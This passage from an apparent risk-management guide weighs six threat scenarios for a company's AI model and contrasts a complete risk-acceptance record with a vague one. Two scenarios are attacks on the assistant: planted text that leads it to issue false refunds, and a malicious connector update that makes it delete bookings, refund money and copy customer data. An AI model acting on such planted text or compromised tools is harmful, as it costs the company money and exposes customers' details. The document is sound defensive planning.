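Before seeing the final estimates, the managing director and the owners set two limits. The expected loss from all six scenarios may not exceed £10,000 a year, about 0.5% of the company's takings. No single event may cost more than £100,000, the amount the company has in the bank. Almost any company could lose everything in some conceivable accident, so the second limit applies only to events expected at least once in 1,000 years.

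| Scenario | Expected loss a year | Worst plausible event | Who signs, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong price at every station | £1,800 | £600, a 10% cut for a full day | Head of operations, 12 months |
| B. Destructive query | £1,200 | £120,000, if the backup fails | Managing director, 30 days |
| C. Refund from planted text | £2,000 | £50 | Head of operations, 6 months |
| D. Account takeovers | £400 | £13,500, for 30 accounts | Head of operations, 12 months |
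| E. Mass refunds from a stolen session | £100 | £62,000, if a manager clears the alert every day for a month | Head of operations, 12 months |
| F. Malicious tool update | £2,500 | £250,000 | Managing director, 90 days, or remove the tool |

The total of £8,000, which already allows for the controls, is only £2,000 below the first limit. If false refunds from planted text happened 80 times a year instead of 40, they would use up that margin, so the acceptance of scenario C reopens if staff find more than 20 in a quarter. At the top of the range for malicious updates, scenario F alone would cost £25,000 a year. The signatures accepting scenarios A, C, D and E take effect only when the controls for those scenarios have passed their tests.

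Scenario B fails the second limit even though its estimated loss is £60,000, because that figure averages deletions that staff can reverse with deletions that cost the full £120,000. With one deletion in 50 years and a restore that fails 45% of the time, the team expects the larger loss about once in 110 years. The managing director gives the team 30 days to make a second copy of the bookings on a disk that staff disconnect after each use, and to test restoring the data from it.

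Scenario F exceeds the second limit by £150,000. The company could remove the refund tool today, but staff would then have to enter about 6,000 small refunds a year by hand. At five minutes each, that would take 500 hours and cost £12,500. Removing the tool would also end scenario C and most of E, saving £2,100, so the net cost would be £10,400 a year. On average, that would be worth paying only if malicious updates happened more often than once every 24 years. The team's central estimate is once in 100 years, with a range from once in 1,000 years to once in ten, so it can't tell from these figures whether removing the tool is worth the cost.

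A better long-term option is for the company's engineers to write their own connector to the payment system, so that the provider's updates no longer reach the assistant. This would take 15 working days and cost £3,000, and they can finish it within 90 days. Until then, the managing director can either remove the tool or accept the risk in writing. Over 90 days, the chance of a malicious update is about 1 in 400 by the central estimate and 1 in 40 at the top of the range. She accepts the risk because entering refunds by hand would make weekend customers wait until Monday. Another director might reasonably refuse to risk the company's survival to spare customers that wait.

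### A complete record and a bad one

The managing director signs this record for scenario F.

| Entry | Record 6 |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The refund connector installs a malicious update overnight. The update deletes bookings, issues refunds and copies customers' details. |
| Estimate | 0.01 events a year × £250,000 = £2,500 a year; range £250 to £25,000 |
| Basis | Separate written guesses by three engineers. The Amazon Q case shows that such an update can happen, not how often. No test. |
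| Controls relied on | None. The refund limit and read-only credential might reduce the loss, but the estimate does not count on them. |
| Limit exceeded | £100,000 for a single event, by £150,000 |
| Who bears the loss | The company, which could not survive it; its staff; and up to 60,000 customers whose addresses and trips could reach strangers. The estimate includes the cost of telling customers but not the harm to them. |
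| Reason for accepting | Removing the tool would delay weekend refunds and take staff about 120 hours over the period. |
| Work during the period | Two engineers replace the connector with the company's own. The company deletes trip records older than a year before the start date. |
| Owner | The managing director, by name, after informing the owners. The head of operations prepared the record. |
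| Dates | 12 October 2026 to 10 January 2027 |
| At the end date | The connector's credential expires. Only the owners can agree to a renewal. |
| Reopens early if | The provider reports a break-in or changes hands; the connector requests a new permission; the company changes the model or adds a tool or credential; staff find a refund that nobody can explain |

The record shows the managing director what she is risking and gives the engineers a deadline that the credential will enforce, but it does not make F any less likely.

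A hurried team might have written this instead:

> Risk: AI security. Rating: medium. The supplier is reputable and we have had no problems since launch. Staff approve anything important. IT has accepted the risk until the new system is ready.

"AI security" could mean any of the six scenarios, so nobody can tell which losses the company has accepted. The rating doesn't help, because all six are rated medium in the risk matrix. The supplier's reputation is poor evidence, since Amazon was reputable when it shipped the attacker's code. The lack of known incidents since launch might be luck, and the writer doesn't say whether anyone searched for false refunds.

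The sentence about approval names a control without defining "important" or giving the date of a test. "IT" is a department, so no particular person is accountable for the decision, and the department probably has no authority to accept a loss larger than the company's savings. The record also leaves out the customers. Because no date or event reopens the acceptance, it will last until the new system arrives, however late, even if the assistant gets new models, tools and credentials.
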